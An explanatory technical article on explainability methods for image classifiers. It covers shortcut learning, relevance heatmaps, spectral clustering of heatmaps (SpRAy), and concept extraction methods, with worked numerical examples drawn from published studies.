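# Grouping images by how a classifier decided, to explain its false positives

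## What it means for two images to be classified in the same way

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse", "aeroplane" or "hummingbird". Its rules aren't written by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels people have given to a set of pictures. The finished classifier may be very accurate, but training doesn't record the grounds on which it assigns a picture to a class. It can put two pictures in the same class on quite different grounds, and some of those grounds also lead it to include pictures that don't belong there. Several methods try to recover these grounds for a whole collection of pictures, group the pictures by them, and use the groups to explain the classifier's mistakes. All of these methods depend on some notion of two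 images being classified "in the same way", which is easy to get wrong.

### From pixels to a class score

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of layers. A layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The first layer receives the pixels, and each later layer receives the previous layer's output. The vector a layer outputs for an image is the image's *activation* at that layer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps the image x to its activation a = h(x) and g maps the activation to the network's output.

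The output is one number per class, the class score or *logit*. At the last step the arithmetic is simple. If the activation at the second-to-last layer has entries a₁ to aₚ, the logit of class k is

y_k = w_k1·a₁ + w_k2·a₂ + … + w_kp·aₚ + b_k

where training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. In the usual set-up the classifier assigns the image to the class with the highest logit. Each product w_kj·a_j is the amount that one entry of the activation added to (or took away from) the score.

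A *false positive* for a class is an image that the model assigns to that class but that is labelled as another, such as an orange that the model classifies as a lemon. The standard test of a classifier counts its right and wrong predictions on labelled images that were not in its training data.

### What accuracy leaves out

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy case in which this check fails completely. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned only where stars occur. At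 least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish them.

Here, position is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of what the label means. (Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the whole decision rule and call the feature it uses a "shortcut feature".) Relying on a shortcut is also called *Clever Hans* behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

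Two classifiers can score about equally well on a class of photographs while relying on different parts of the image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patches of an image. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. Over all 20 classes, the neural network scored 72.12 per cent in average precision (a measure of how reliably a model ranks the true members of a class above everything else) and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99. For the class "horse", they scored 81.60 and 80.45 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The neural network was relying on the horse and rider, while on many of the images the Fisher vector classifier was relying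 on a source tag in the corner.

The difference showed up in a *heatmap*, or relevance map, which gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, the method divides a neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score. People view these scores as a coloured overlay on the photograph.

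Looking at overlays works for a few dozen images, but it is slow, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say it does not scale to whole datasets. It can also miss patterns. They had inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes and still missed a second shortcut, this one in the neural network, which they found only when they compared the heatmaps with one another by computer. Relevance along the edge of one image looks like noise, and there is reason to attribute it to the model only when many images show it. Fel and colleagues add that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but the viewer has to work out what in them mattered.

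### Decision strategies

We are therefore looking for a *decision strategy*, which is a pattern of evidence that a model uses in the same way across many inputs to reach the same prediction. A single image can be an example of a strategy, but it isn't enough to show that the strategy exists.

A non-linear classifier can use several strategies for the same class. A linear model gives each feature one weight, which applies to every input. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with models that separate one species of iris from two others by flower measurements. Their linear model relies on sepal width for every flower, while their non-linear model relies on different mixtures of sepal width and sepal length for different flowers, so no single set of weights describes all its decisions. Similarly, a deep network may detect one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or its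 bow. Averaging the heatmaps over all ships hides these differences, because the average only highlights the centre of the picture.

Even with fixed weights, the evidence differs from input to input, because it is made up of each feature's *contribution* (weight times value), and the values differ. The last layer of a neural network is linear in this sense, and the contributions to a logit still vary from image to image.

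Two images can be similar in their pixels, their activations, the label the model predicts, or the evidence that produced the label. Only similarity of evidence means that the model used the same strategy for both. An invented example shows how the other kinds of similarity can fail to match similarity of evidence. Suppose a network's second-to-last layer has three entries, which respond to grass, fur and the shape of a dog's face, and the weights for the class "St Bernard" are 0, 2 and 1, with no constant term.

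| Image | Activation (grass, fur, face) | Contributions to the logit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 5 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 5 |
| C | 5, 0.5, 4 | 0, 1, 4 | 5 |

All three images get the same label, and even the same score. By activation, A is closer to C (a distance of about 3.4) than to B (a distance of 5), mostly because A and C both have a lawn in them. By evidence, A and B are identical and C is the odd one out, since the network accepted it mainly for its face. The grass comes from Fel and colleagues, who point out that a grass concept may matter a great deal for describing a network's activation on a photograph of a St Bernard and not matter at all for the classification. (Real layers are much wider, often with about two thousand entries, and few of the entries stand for anything so easy to name.)

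Pixels are an even worse guide to whether two images were classified in the same way. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the raw horse photographs, the groups followed the layout and colours of the scene. This grouping doesn't use the model, so it would be the same for any classifier.

A model's predicted probabilities are more detailed than its predicted label, but they may still not show a difference in the evidence it used. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) provides a rough test, though it compares models trained on gene data rather than images within one model. The models fell into distinct groups by the features that explanation methods credited. Grouping them by predicted probabilities instead returned a single group in 97 of 100 runs, and the agreement between the two groupings was about 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also cautions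 that different explanations don't always reflect different mechanisms. If two features carry overlapping information, training may divide the weight between them differently, and the explanations will then differ even though the underlying mechanism is the same.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) was an early proposal to group tabular data by evidence, using the example of grouping people in a census dataset by how much each feature had contributed to their predicted income. This has practical advantages over grouping by the features themselves. The contributions of age, years of schooling and other features are all measured in the unit of the model's output, and a difference between two people affects the grouping only if it affected the prediction.

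### Two awkward cases

The definition should give sensible answers even when appearances mislead, as when two images look alike but are classified differently. Many of the aeroplane photographs in PASCAL VOC show aircraft in flight against a clear blue sky, and a grouping of the raw images puts them together, as a person would. The neural network's heatmaps separate them. For most aeroplane images the relevance lies on the body of the aircraft, but for some of the blue-sky pictures Lapuschkin and colleagues found it concentrated along the top and bottom borders. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the oblong photographs by copying the edge pixels, which produces a smooth blue band when the picture is of the sky. The band had become evidence for "aeroplane", so two photographs of much the same scene can fall under different strategies. The strategies overlap, however.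 By the researchers' measurements, the network did not depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes, so the border only added to the other evidence in the second group.

The reverse case comes from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which searched for shortcuts in ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. About 15 per cent of ImageNet's training images for "hummingbird" show a bird feeder, and a further 15 per cent show part of one. The researchers collected photographs from the web that show a feeder but no hummingbird, and four different ImageNet models classified them as "hummingbird". Some of these photographs show bees on the feeder. "Bee" is also an ImageNet class, so the models could have answered correctly, but the feeder outweighed the bees. Pictures of an empty feeder and of feeding bees have different subjects, but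 the model classifies both as "hummingbird" because of the feeder, so by the definition they share a strategy.

An ordinary photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder is not necessarily classified in the same way as a photograph of a feeder alone. Even if the feeder is enough on its own, the model may still have used the bird when there was one. To find out, we have to look at the contributions to the logit for that particular image. Neuhaus and colleagues break the logit into parts, one of which tracks the feeder, so we can see how much that part added for each image. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't help, because the shortcut gives the right answer on photographs that contain both bird and feeder.

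### Groups and drawings of groups

The evidence behind two classifications can be more or less similar, as the aeroplanes show, so somebody or something has to decide where one strategy stops and the next begins. This is usually done with a clustering algorithm, which takes a set of vectors and a measure of the distance between them and assigns each vector to a group. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) applies one called K-medoids to vectors of feature contributions. K-medoids picks K of the vectors at random as provisional centres, assigns every other vector to the nearest centre, replaces each centre with the member closest to the rest of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The user chooses K and the distance measure, and an algorithm of this type will return K groups whether or not the data contain them. It also gives no reasons for its assignments,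 as Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues observe in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), so a person still has to look into each group and work out what its members have in common.

A two-dimensional projection instead takes the same vectors, which may have hundreds of entries, and gives each one a position on a flat page. The method t-SNE first converts the distances between vectors into affinities P_ij, which are high for close neighbours. It then moves the points on the page so that the affinities Q_ij computed from their positions match the originals as closely as possible, by reducing the sum of P_ij·log(P_ij/Q_ij) over all pairs. UMAP, a more recent method, also prioritises short distances over long ones, as *UMAP* (2018) acknowledges. Both methods return only two coordinates per image, so neither assigns images to groups. Where a published plot has coloured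 islands, the colours came from a separate calculation, and the reader picks out the islands by eye.

Well-separated islands in a t-SNE plot do not prove that the data are well separated, although data that do fall into well-separated clusters will generally appear that way. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that for any clustered dataset there is another, with separation as weak as one likes, that yields exactly the same t-SNE plots. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the method's output unchanged, so the points can be made almost equally far apart without altering the plot. This preserves the order of neighbours, so the plot can correctly show which points are nearest to each other without showing how much nearer they are. The proof covers only t-SNE, but *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that in UMAP plots too, the sizes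 and relative positions of clusters may not reflect those in the original data. A gap between two islands of images is therefore a reason to measure the distances between their evidence vectors.

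## Grouping images by their heatmaps

An image's heatmap is the most direct choice of evidence vector. If two images have similar heatmaps, the classifier relied on the same regions in both, so clustering heatmaps should group images that share a decision strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues based *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, on this idea. They used it to find the blue borders on the aeroplane photographs.

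### Dividing a class score among the pixels

SpRAy can start from any kind of heatmap, but its inventors used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. Its conservation rule requires the relevances of all d pixels to add up to that score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Let R_j be the relevance of neuron j, and let z_ij be what neuron i in the layer below contributed to it, which is usually the activation of i times the weight between them. Neuron i then receives

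R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (z_1j + z_2j + …) ] · R_j

For any one neuron j the fractions add up to 1, so no relevance disappears on the way down.

A made-up network with two pixels and two hidden neurons, A and B, shows the arithmetic. The pixels have the values 2 and 1, and the class score is 1 × A + 0.5 × B.

| Hidden neuron | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 | Neuron's value | Neuron's relevance |
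|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| B | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

The score is 6, of which A supplied 4 and B supplied 2. The two pixels contributed equally to A, so each gets 2 from it. They contributed to B in the ratio three to one, so pixel 1 gets 1.5 and pixel 2 gets 0.5. In total, pixel 1 has a relevance of 3.5 and pixel 2 has a relevance of 2.5, which add up to the score of 6.

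When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the relevance scores become very large. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron, the denominator is 0.1, and the inputs receive 30 times and −29 times the neuron's relevance. Practitioners therefore use variants of the rule. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive inputs together receive twice the neuron's relevance and the negative inputs together receive −1 times it, so the total is preserved. A "flat" rule gives every input the same relevance, regardless of its contribution.

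Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ-rule for their neural network, and the ε-rule and the flat rule for the Fisher vector classifier. The flat rule spreads the relevance of each image patch evenly over its pixels, which makes the Fisher vector heatmaps blurrier than the network's. Because the blur comes from the analysis, it isn't evidence of which model has the sounder strategy.

### From heatmaps to groups

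SpRAy analyzes one class at a time. For each test image of the class, the researchers computed a heatmap and shrank it to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance inside each cell. The smaller heatmaps are faster to compare and less sensitive to noise. They also all have the same shape, whereas the original heatmaps could differ because the Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any proportions. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same results.

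Each image is now a list of 400 numbers. The next step turns the collection into a graph, in which every image has a link to the k images with the most similar heatmaps. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of images. They counted a link in either direction as a link between both images, and wrote w_ij = 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other. If W is the table of all these values and D is a table with each image's number of links on its diagonal, the *graph Laplacian* is

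L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L show how close the graph is to splitting into separate pieces. Suppose each image i has a number v_i. Then vᵀLv equals the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all linked pairs, which is zero only if linked images always have the same number. In a graph with several unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number and the sum is still zero, so L has one zero eigenvalue for each piece.

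If four images have one link between the first and second and another between the third and fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. Adding a link between the second and third images changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. All four images are now connected, but the second eigenvalue is still fairly small because only one link joins the two pairs.

Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate pieces, so analysts look for a run of eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an *eigengap*. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues were zero and the jump after them was obvious. At 0.4, the four were no longer exactly zero, but the jump still came after the fourth. At 0.8, the curves overlapped too much for the eigenvalues to show how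 many curves there were.

An ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means then groups the images by their entries in the eigenvectors. (The researchers used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.) Such an algorithm returns as many groups as the user asks for. The eigengap partly addresses this problem by giving a reason to choose a particular number, which may be one. A person then looks through the images and heatmaps in each group.

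The published plots of these groups use t-SNE, with distances computed from the neighbour graph W. The islands in the plots match the clusters closely, but this is not independent evidence that the groups are real, because the clusters also come from W.

### The horses and the source tag

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horses jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and its rider, and another on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. The other two relied on the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. For both the raw photographs and the neural network's heatmaps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group.

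About a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag, which comes from an online collection of horse pictures. The researchers already knew about it from reading heatmaps by hand, so finding it again served as a check on SpRAy. The Fisher vector classifier was prone to this kind of shortcut because it describes each region of an image with a separate set of numbers. Training could therefore give a large weight to a pattern at the bottom left without changing the weight of the same pattern elsewhere.

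The images in these groups are all labelled "horse", so none of them can be a false positive for "horse". A group also shows only that the heatmaps are similar, not that the tag affected the classification. To test whether it did, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in that corner vanished, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the neural network's output. They also put a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier mistook it for a horse only after they pasted the tag into the corner.

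The car is a false positive made on purpose. Its two pictures differ only in the tag, so the tag must have changed the classification, and it did so with no horse in the picture. The cluster alone couldn't show this, because photographs with relevance in the same corner might have something else in common, such as one photographer's style, or the heatmap method might have put the relevance in the wrong place. The edit doesn't show how many ordinary photographs the classifier gets wrong because of the tag. PASCAL VOC is a poor place to look for such errors, because there the tag is a peculiarity of the horse pictures.

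Both classifiers recognised a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without, but they did so for different reasons. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's heatmaps showed no relevance there, only on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles mostly show a horse in mid-jump from the front, and the network happened to do well on that pose. The recognition rates alone would have suggested that both classifiers used the hurdles.

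### The border on the aeroplanes

Using SpRAy, the researchers discovered that the neural network relied on the padding at the top and bottom of some aeroplane photographs. They had missed this when they read the heatmaps by hand. The heatmaps for "aeroplane" had unusually large jumps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, a sign of clearly separate groups.

The researchers tested the suspected strategy by making the photographs square in six ways. Besides copying the edge pixels, as in training, they mirrored part of the picture, cropped it, or filled the extra space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative to copying lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. So the network had learned to treat a smooth border as evidence of an aeroplane,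 more so when the border was sky blue than when it was a random colour.

The more interesting test for false positives used photographs not labelled "aeroplane". Padding them with a suitable plain colour raised their aeroplane score. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which were padded above and below, than for the roughly 900 portrait ones, which were padded at the sides. This difference fits the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network might produce many false positives if connected to a camera pointed at the sky. This is plausible, but they measured the average change in the score, not how many pictures changed class, so the evidence is weaker than for the car.

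### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet has a thousand classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automated the comparison in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They put the leading eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a table, so each row describes one heatmap in a few numbers. They then clustered the rows several times, with a different number of clusters each time, and scored how cleanly the clusters separated.

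The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. If x_i is the row for heatmap i, μ_k the mean of cluster k, and μ the mean of all the rows, the two spreads are

S_between = Σ_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

S_within = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) (x_i − μ_k)(x_i − μ_k)ᵀ

The analysis looks for the directions in which the first is largest relative to the second, and the values it reaches there give the separability R(C) of a clustering C. A class's overall score τ is the average over all the clusterings tried:

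τ = (1 / number of clusterings) · Σ_C R(C)

In one dimension, R is the spread between clusters divided by the spread within them. For the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}, R is 40.5/1 = 40.5. For {0, 4} and {6, 10}, it is 18/16, or about 1.1.

Anders and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes in this way for VGG16, a widely used image network. "Laptop" ranked highest because of a large cluster of near-copies of one picture. Other classes had a cluster with an obvious oddity, such as a watermark in "garbage truck" and the head of the mannequin wearing the item in "stole" (the garment).

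To check the ranking, the researchers inspected 103 classes by hand and noted whether each seemed to contain a shortcut, a judgment they acknowledge was subjective. Among the 20 classes with the highest τ, the score predicted well which ones did. Among 63 classes picked at random and the 20 with the lowest τ, it did little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained shortcuts. The method also missed some of the shortcuts that the researchers had planted in a simpler dataset. The score is therefore useful for choosing which classes to inspect first, but not for ruling classes out.

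### The same object in two corners

*StrategyAtlas* (Collaris and van Wijk, 2022) is an interactive program that groups tabular data by how important each feature was to each prediction. It projects these importance values onto a flat map and treats clusters on the map as different model strategies. To interpret a cluster, the user can see how the importance of one feature varies across the map, compare the distributions of several features, or have the program fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that separates the cluster from the rest of the data. The user starts from clusters in a projection, so the usual doubts about their size and separation apply.

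Contributions are easier to compare for tables than for photographs. The age column contains everyone's age, so we can compare its contributions for two people directly. Each entry of a heatmap stands for a place in the image, and the same thing can appear in different places. Suppose we shrink the heatmaps to four cells, and a classifier accepts three images for the reasons in this invented table. The last column gives the relevance in a hidden layer with two channels, one for tags and one for fences.

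| Image | Evidence | Heatmap (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Hidden relevance (tag, fence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | tag, top left | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Q | tag, bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| R | fence, top left | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6 |

P and R have identical heatmaps, while those of P and Q are about 8.5 apart. SpRAy would therefore group one tag with the fence and separate it from the other tag. Comparing the hidden relevances correctly groups the two tags together and separates them from the fence.

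The horse study contains a mild case of this. SpRAy split the source tag, a single shortcut, into two groups, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs, probably because the tag covers different cells once both shapes are converted to 20 × 20 grids. The split did no harm, since anyone looking at the two groups could see the same tag in both. It would be worse if an object's position varied so much that its images formed no group. The shortcuts that pixel heatmaps have revealed tend to have a fixed position or angle, like a tag in a corner, a band along the edge or a laptop always drawn from the same angle. The single connected group formed by the neural network's horse heatmaps therefore did not prove that the network had only one strategy for horses.

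Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested, as future work, taking the Fourier transform of each heatmap before clustering. The transform rewrites the heatmap as a sum of waves, and moving a pattern mostly changes how the waves line up, not how strong they are. Comparing only the strengths would therefore group P and Q together. But it would leave R with them, because it still doesn't account for what was in the relevant spot.

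The more promising solution is to cluster relevance in the hidden layers, as Anders and colleagues did. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes relevance for every layer on its way to the pixels, so the analyst can stop at a hidden layer. Later layers tend to respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. Some dependence on position remains, because a hidden layer in a network like VGG16 consists of many small maps (the channels), each with its own grid of positions. Adding up the relevance within each channel removes this dependence. The conservation rule makes these sums meaningful, because each is the part of the class score that passed through that channel.

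The best layer depended on the shortcut. Anders and colleagues computed τ for relevance at the input and at several hidden layers. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", τ was highest at the input. The clusters that contributed most contained laptop lids drawn from one angle on a white background, and bicycle pictures with a distinctive grey border and a watermark. These features all stay in the same place across images. For "swimming trunks", τ peaked at the fourth layer. Using relevance at that layer, they divided the images into 32 clusters and left out each in turn to see how far τ fell. The two clusters whose removal lowered τ most contained pictures that really showed swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as them.

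The mannequin heads, which appear in various places and poses, show the effect of depth more directly. The researchers fitted a direction in a layer's activations that separates pictures of stoles with a mannequin head from those without one, then used heatmaps to see which pixels this direction depended on. It responded to both the stole and the head at layer 4, but almost only to the head at layer 10. For the laptop lid the order was reversed. The heatmaps showed its whole outline at layer 4 and only its corners at layer 10. There are only a handful of cases, and they concern a fitted direction rather than the clusters, but they support the idea that movable objects are easier to isolate deeper in the network.

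Hidden activations can look ordinary even when a network has learned a shortcut, so the seemingly simpler method of clustering them without relevance may miss it. Anders and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the training images of aeroplanes, trained a network, and looked for the marked images as outliers among the activations. The result was barely better than chance. When they instead put the patch on images from all classes and relabelled those images as aeroplanes, the same procedure found them perfectly. Their explanation is that a mislabelled truck with a patch looks odd among aeroplanes, whereas an aeroplane with a patch still has its other usual features. The test didn't include relevance, so it doesn't show that relevance would have succeeded.

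Hidden layers are also harder to interpret than pixel heatmaps, because most channels have no name and respond to several unrelated things, whereas a heatmap cell corresponds to a visible part of the photograph. Even when a cluster is as easy to interpret as the one with the bare-chested men, a person has to decide whether the classifier should rely on the shared feature.

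## Finding the concepts in which a strategy is described

Single channels are hard to interpret, so a list of them is a poor description of a strategy. Concept extraction is a way to find better units, called *concepts*. Each concept is a direction in a layer's activation space and can combine many channels. To interpret a concept, people look at the image patches that express it most strongly. If the extraction went well, these patches share something visible, such as foam on a cup of coffee.

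### One equation, several constraints

Put the activations of n images in a table A, with one row per image and one column for each of the layer's p entries. Fel and colleagues showed that the main extraction methods all look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ U·Vᵀ

V holds k concepts, each a list of p numbers. U has one row per image, u = (u₁, …, u_k), whose entries are the *concept coefficients*. They measure how strongly each concept is present, so the image's activation is roughly

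a ≈ u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂ + … + u_k·v_k

Each method chooses U and V to minimize the squared differences between A and U·Vᵀ. The methods differ in the values they allow for U and V, which determines what a strategy can look like.

Suppose a layer has two entries, one for wheels and one for a police logo, and we want two concepts for the class "police van" from three invented pictures.

| Picture | Activation (wheel, logo) | k-means coefficients | PCA coefficients | Non-negative coefficients |
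|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel only | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 2.8, 2.8 | 4, 0 |
| Logo only | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 2.8, −2.8 | 0, 4 |
| Whole van | 4, 4 | 1, 0 | 5.7, 0 | 4, 4 |

K-means sorts the activations into k clusters and uses the cluster centres as concepts. Each row of U contains a single 1, so each picture gets exactly one concept. Here the wheel and the whole van share a cluster with its centre at (4, 2), and the logo has a cluster to itself. (Putting the van with the logo would fit equally well.) The van therefore has the same coefficients as the wheel, and they don't reflect its logo. A third cluster would reproduce the van exactly, but as a separate concept, with nothing to show that the van combines the other two pictures.

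Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles to each other (VᵀV = I) and allows negative coefficients. No other factorisation with the same number of concepts has a smaller error. In the example, its first concept is "wheel plus logo" and its second is "wheel minus logo". The factorisation is exact, but it is hard to say what the logo picture's −2.8 of "wheel minus logo" looks like. PCA also finds concepts that vary between pictures so, as Fel and colleagues point out, it may miss the dog's head in a class of dog pictures, because nearly every picture has one.

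Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so concepts can only add to the activation. This tends to make them parts. The van's activation is then 4 of "wheel" plus 4 of "logo", and a strategy can be a combination of concepts. A concept that adds to the activation can still lower the class score, because the weights of the last layer may be negative. Unlike PCA's concepts, NMF's need not be at right angles, so two of them can share channels.

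NMF finds the wheel and the logo here only because one picture contains just the wheel and another just the logo. If those two pictures had activations of (4, 1) and (1, 4) instead, "wheel" and "logo" would still reproduce all the activations, but the two pictures' activations could also serve as the concepts, with the van as 0.8 of each. The same network and photographs can therefore support more than one set of concepts.

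A *sparse autoencoder* computes the coefficients with a neural network ψ, so that U = ψ(A), and keeps most of them at zero. It often has several times as many concepts as the layer has entries, but it describes each image, and so each strategy, with only a few of them.

### Segments, grid positions and crops

The best-known methods differ in their constraints and in what they put in the rows of A. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, which applies k-means to pieces of photographs. They took 50 images of a class and divided each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects. ACE resizes every segment to the network's input size, records its activation, clusters the activations, and discards segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.

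Because the rows are segments, one photograph can contain several ACE concepts, but each segment belongs to only one. The discarding step makes the clusters tidier, but it can also remove something the network used. For example, it is meant to remove grass that appears behind only one police van, and it would do so even if the network had relied on the grass in that picture.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced k-means with NMF. Its method, ICE, uses the activation at each position in the layer's grid as a row of the matrix that NMF factorizes, instead of cutting up the photographs. The coefficients therefore show where in the image a concept occurs, and averaging a concept's coefficients over the grid gives one coefficient for the whole image.

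*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but on random rectangular crops, after averaging each crop's activations over all positions. It prefers crops because ACE fills the area around a segment with a fixed value, which may itself affect the network, while training already includes crops for many current networks. ICE pools the positions into one table and fits a single set of directions to all of them, so two patches of grass with similar activations should get the same concept. ICE's equations therefore don't support *CRAFT*'s objection that ICE treats grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as different concepts.

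### The comparison that favoured NMF

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the second-to-last layers of three networks (EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2), using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. The images were probably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF | Better |
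|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | lower |
| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 | higher |
| Instability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 | lower |
| Difference between the real and reconstructed distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | lower |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | lower |

Reconstruction error is the size of what U·Vᵀ leaves out, relative to the size of the activations. All three methods leave out a lot, which matters for any mistake that depends on the missing part.

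The paper defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are *not* zero, but its sparsity column appears to give the share that are zero. Under the stated definition, k-means should have a value close to 0, because it gives each image only one non-zero coefficient, and PCA should have a value close to 1, because its coefficients are almost never exactly zero. If the column does count zeros, the value of 0.95 for k-means implies 20 concepts, and NMF uses about 11 of them for an average image.

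To measure instability, the researchers ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images. They paired concepts from different runs to get the best overall match, then computed each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The paper calls the measure "stability", but lower values are better, so the table presumably shows one minus the similarity. PCA was far less stable than the other two methods.

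On ResNet-50, NMF is not the sole best method on any of the five measures. The researchers chose it as a compromise because it reconstructs almost as well as PCA, its concepts are nearly as repeatable as those of k-means, the most repeatable method, and it can represent combinations of concepts. They also cite earlier user studies in which people could understand NMF's concepts. The comparison left out sparse autoencoders, although the paper shows a few concepts from a small one.

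They chose the second-to-last layer because the results of the measurements at four depths of ResNet-50 tended to be better towards the end of the network. The class score is also linear in this layer's entries, so each concept's contribution to the score has an exact formula, a property that Zhang and colleagues had already used. But the five measures assess only how well a factorisation describes the activations. Concepts that describe them well may hardly affect the classification, as with the St Bernard's grass.

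### What the settings leave out

All of these methods require the user to choose the images, the layer and the number of concepts in advance, and each choice rules out some strategies.

The images usually come from one class. CRAFT selects them by the class the network predicts and ignores their labels. Its inventors argue that selecting only correctly classified images would hide biases and failures, which is clearly right for false positives. But a rare kind of false positive may contribute too few crops to get its own concept.

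To get coefficients for an image that played no part in the extraction, the method keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative u for which u·Vᵀ is closest to the image's activation. This always produces an answer, even when nothing in V fits the image well. The CRAFT paper opens with a ResNet-50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts from the shovel class, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter typical of people clearing snow. Concepts extracted from shovel pictures are unlikely to include a spacesuit, so the method had to use the nearest available concept instead. The network may really have treated the suit as ski pants, but the method would have produced a similar explanation even if it had not.

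The choice of layer affects which concepts can be found. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3, another ImageNet network. Earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects, so they chose one in between. Near the output, a network also merges the different things that indicate a class, so concepts found there can be merged too. When nobody can interpret a concept, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that express it most and factorises them again at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. The second-to-last layer is therefore convenient for calculating contributions but may be too late to tell some strategies apart.

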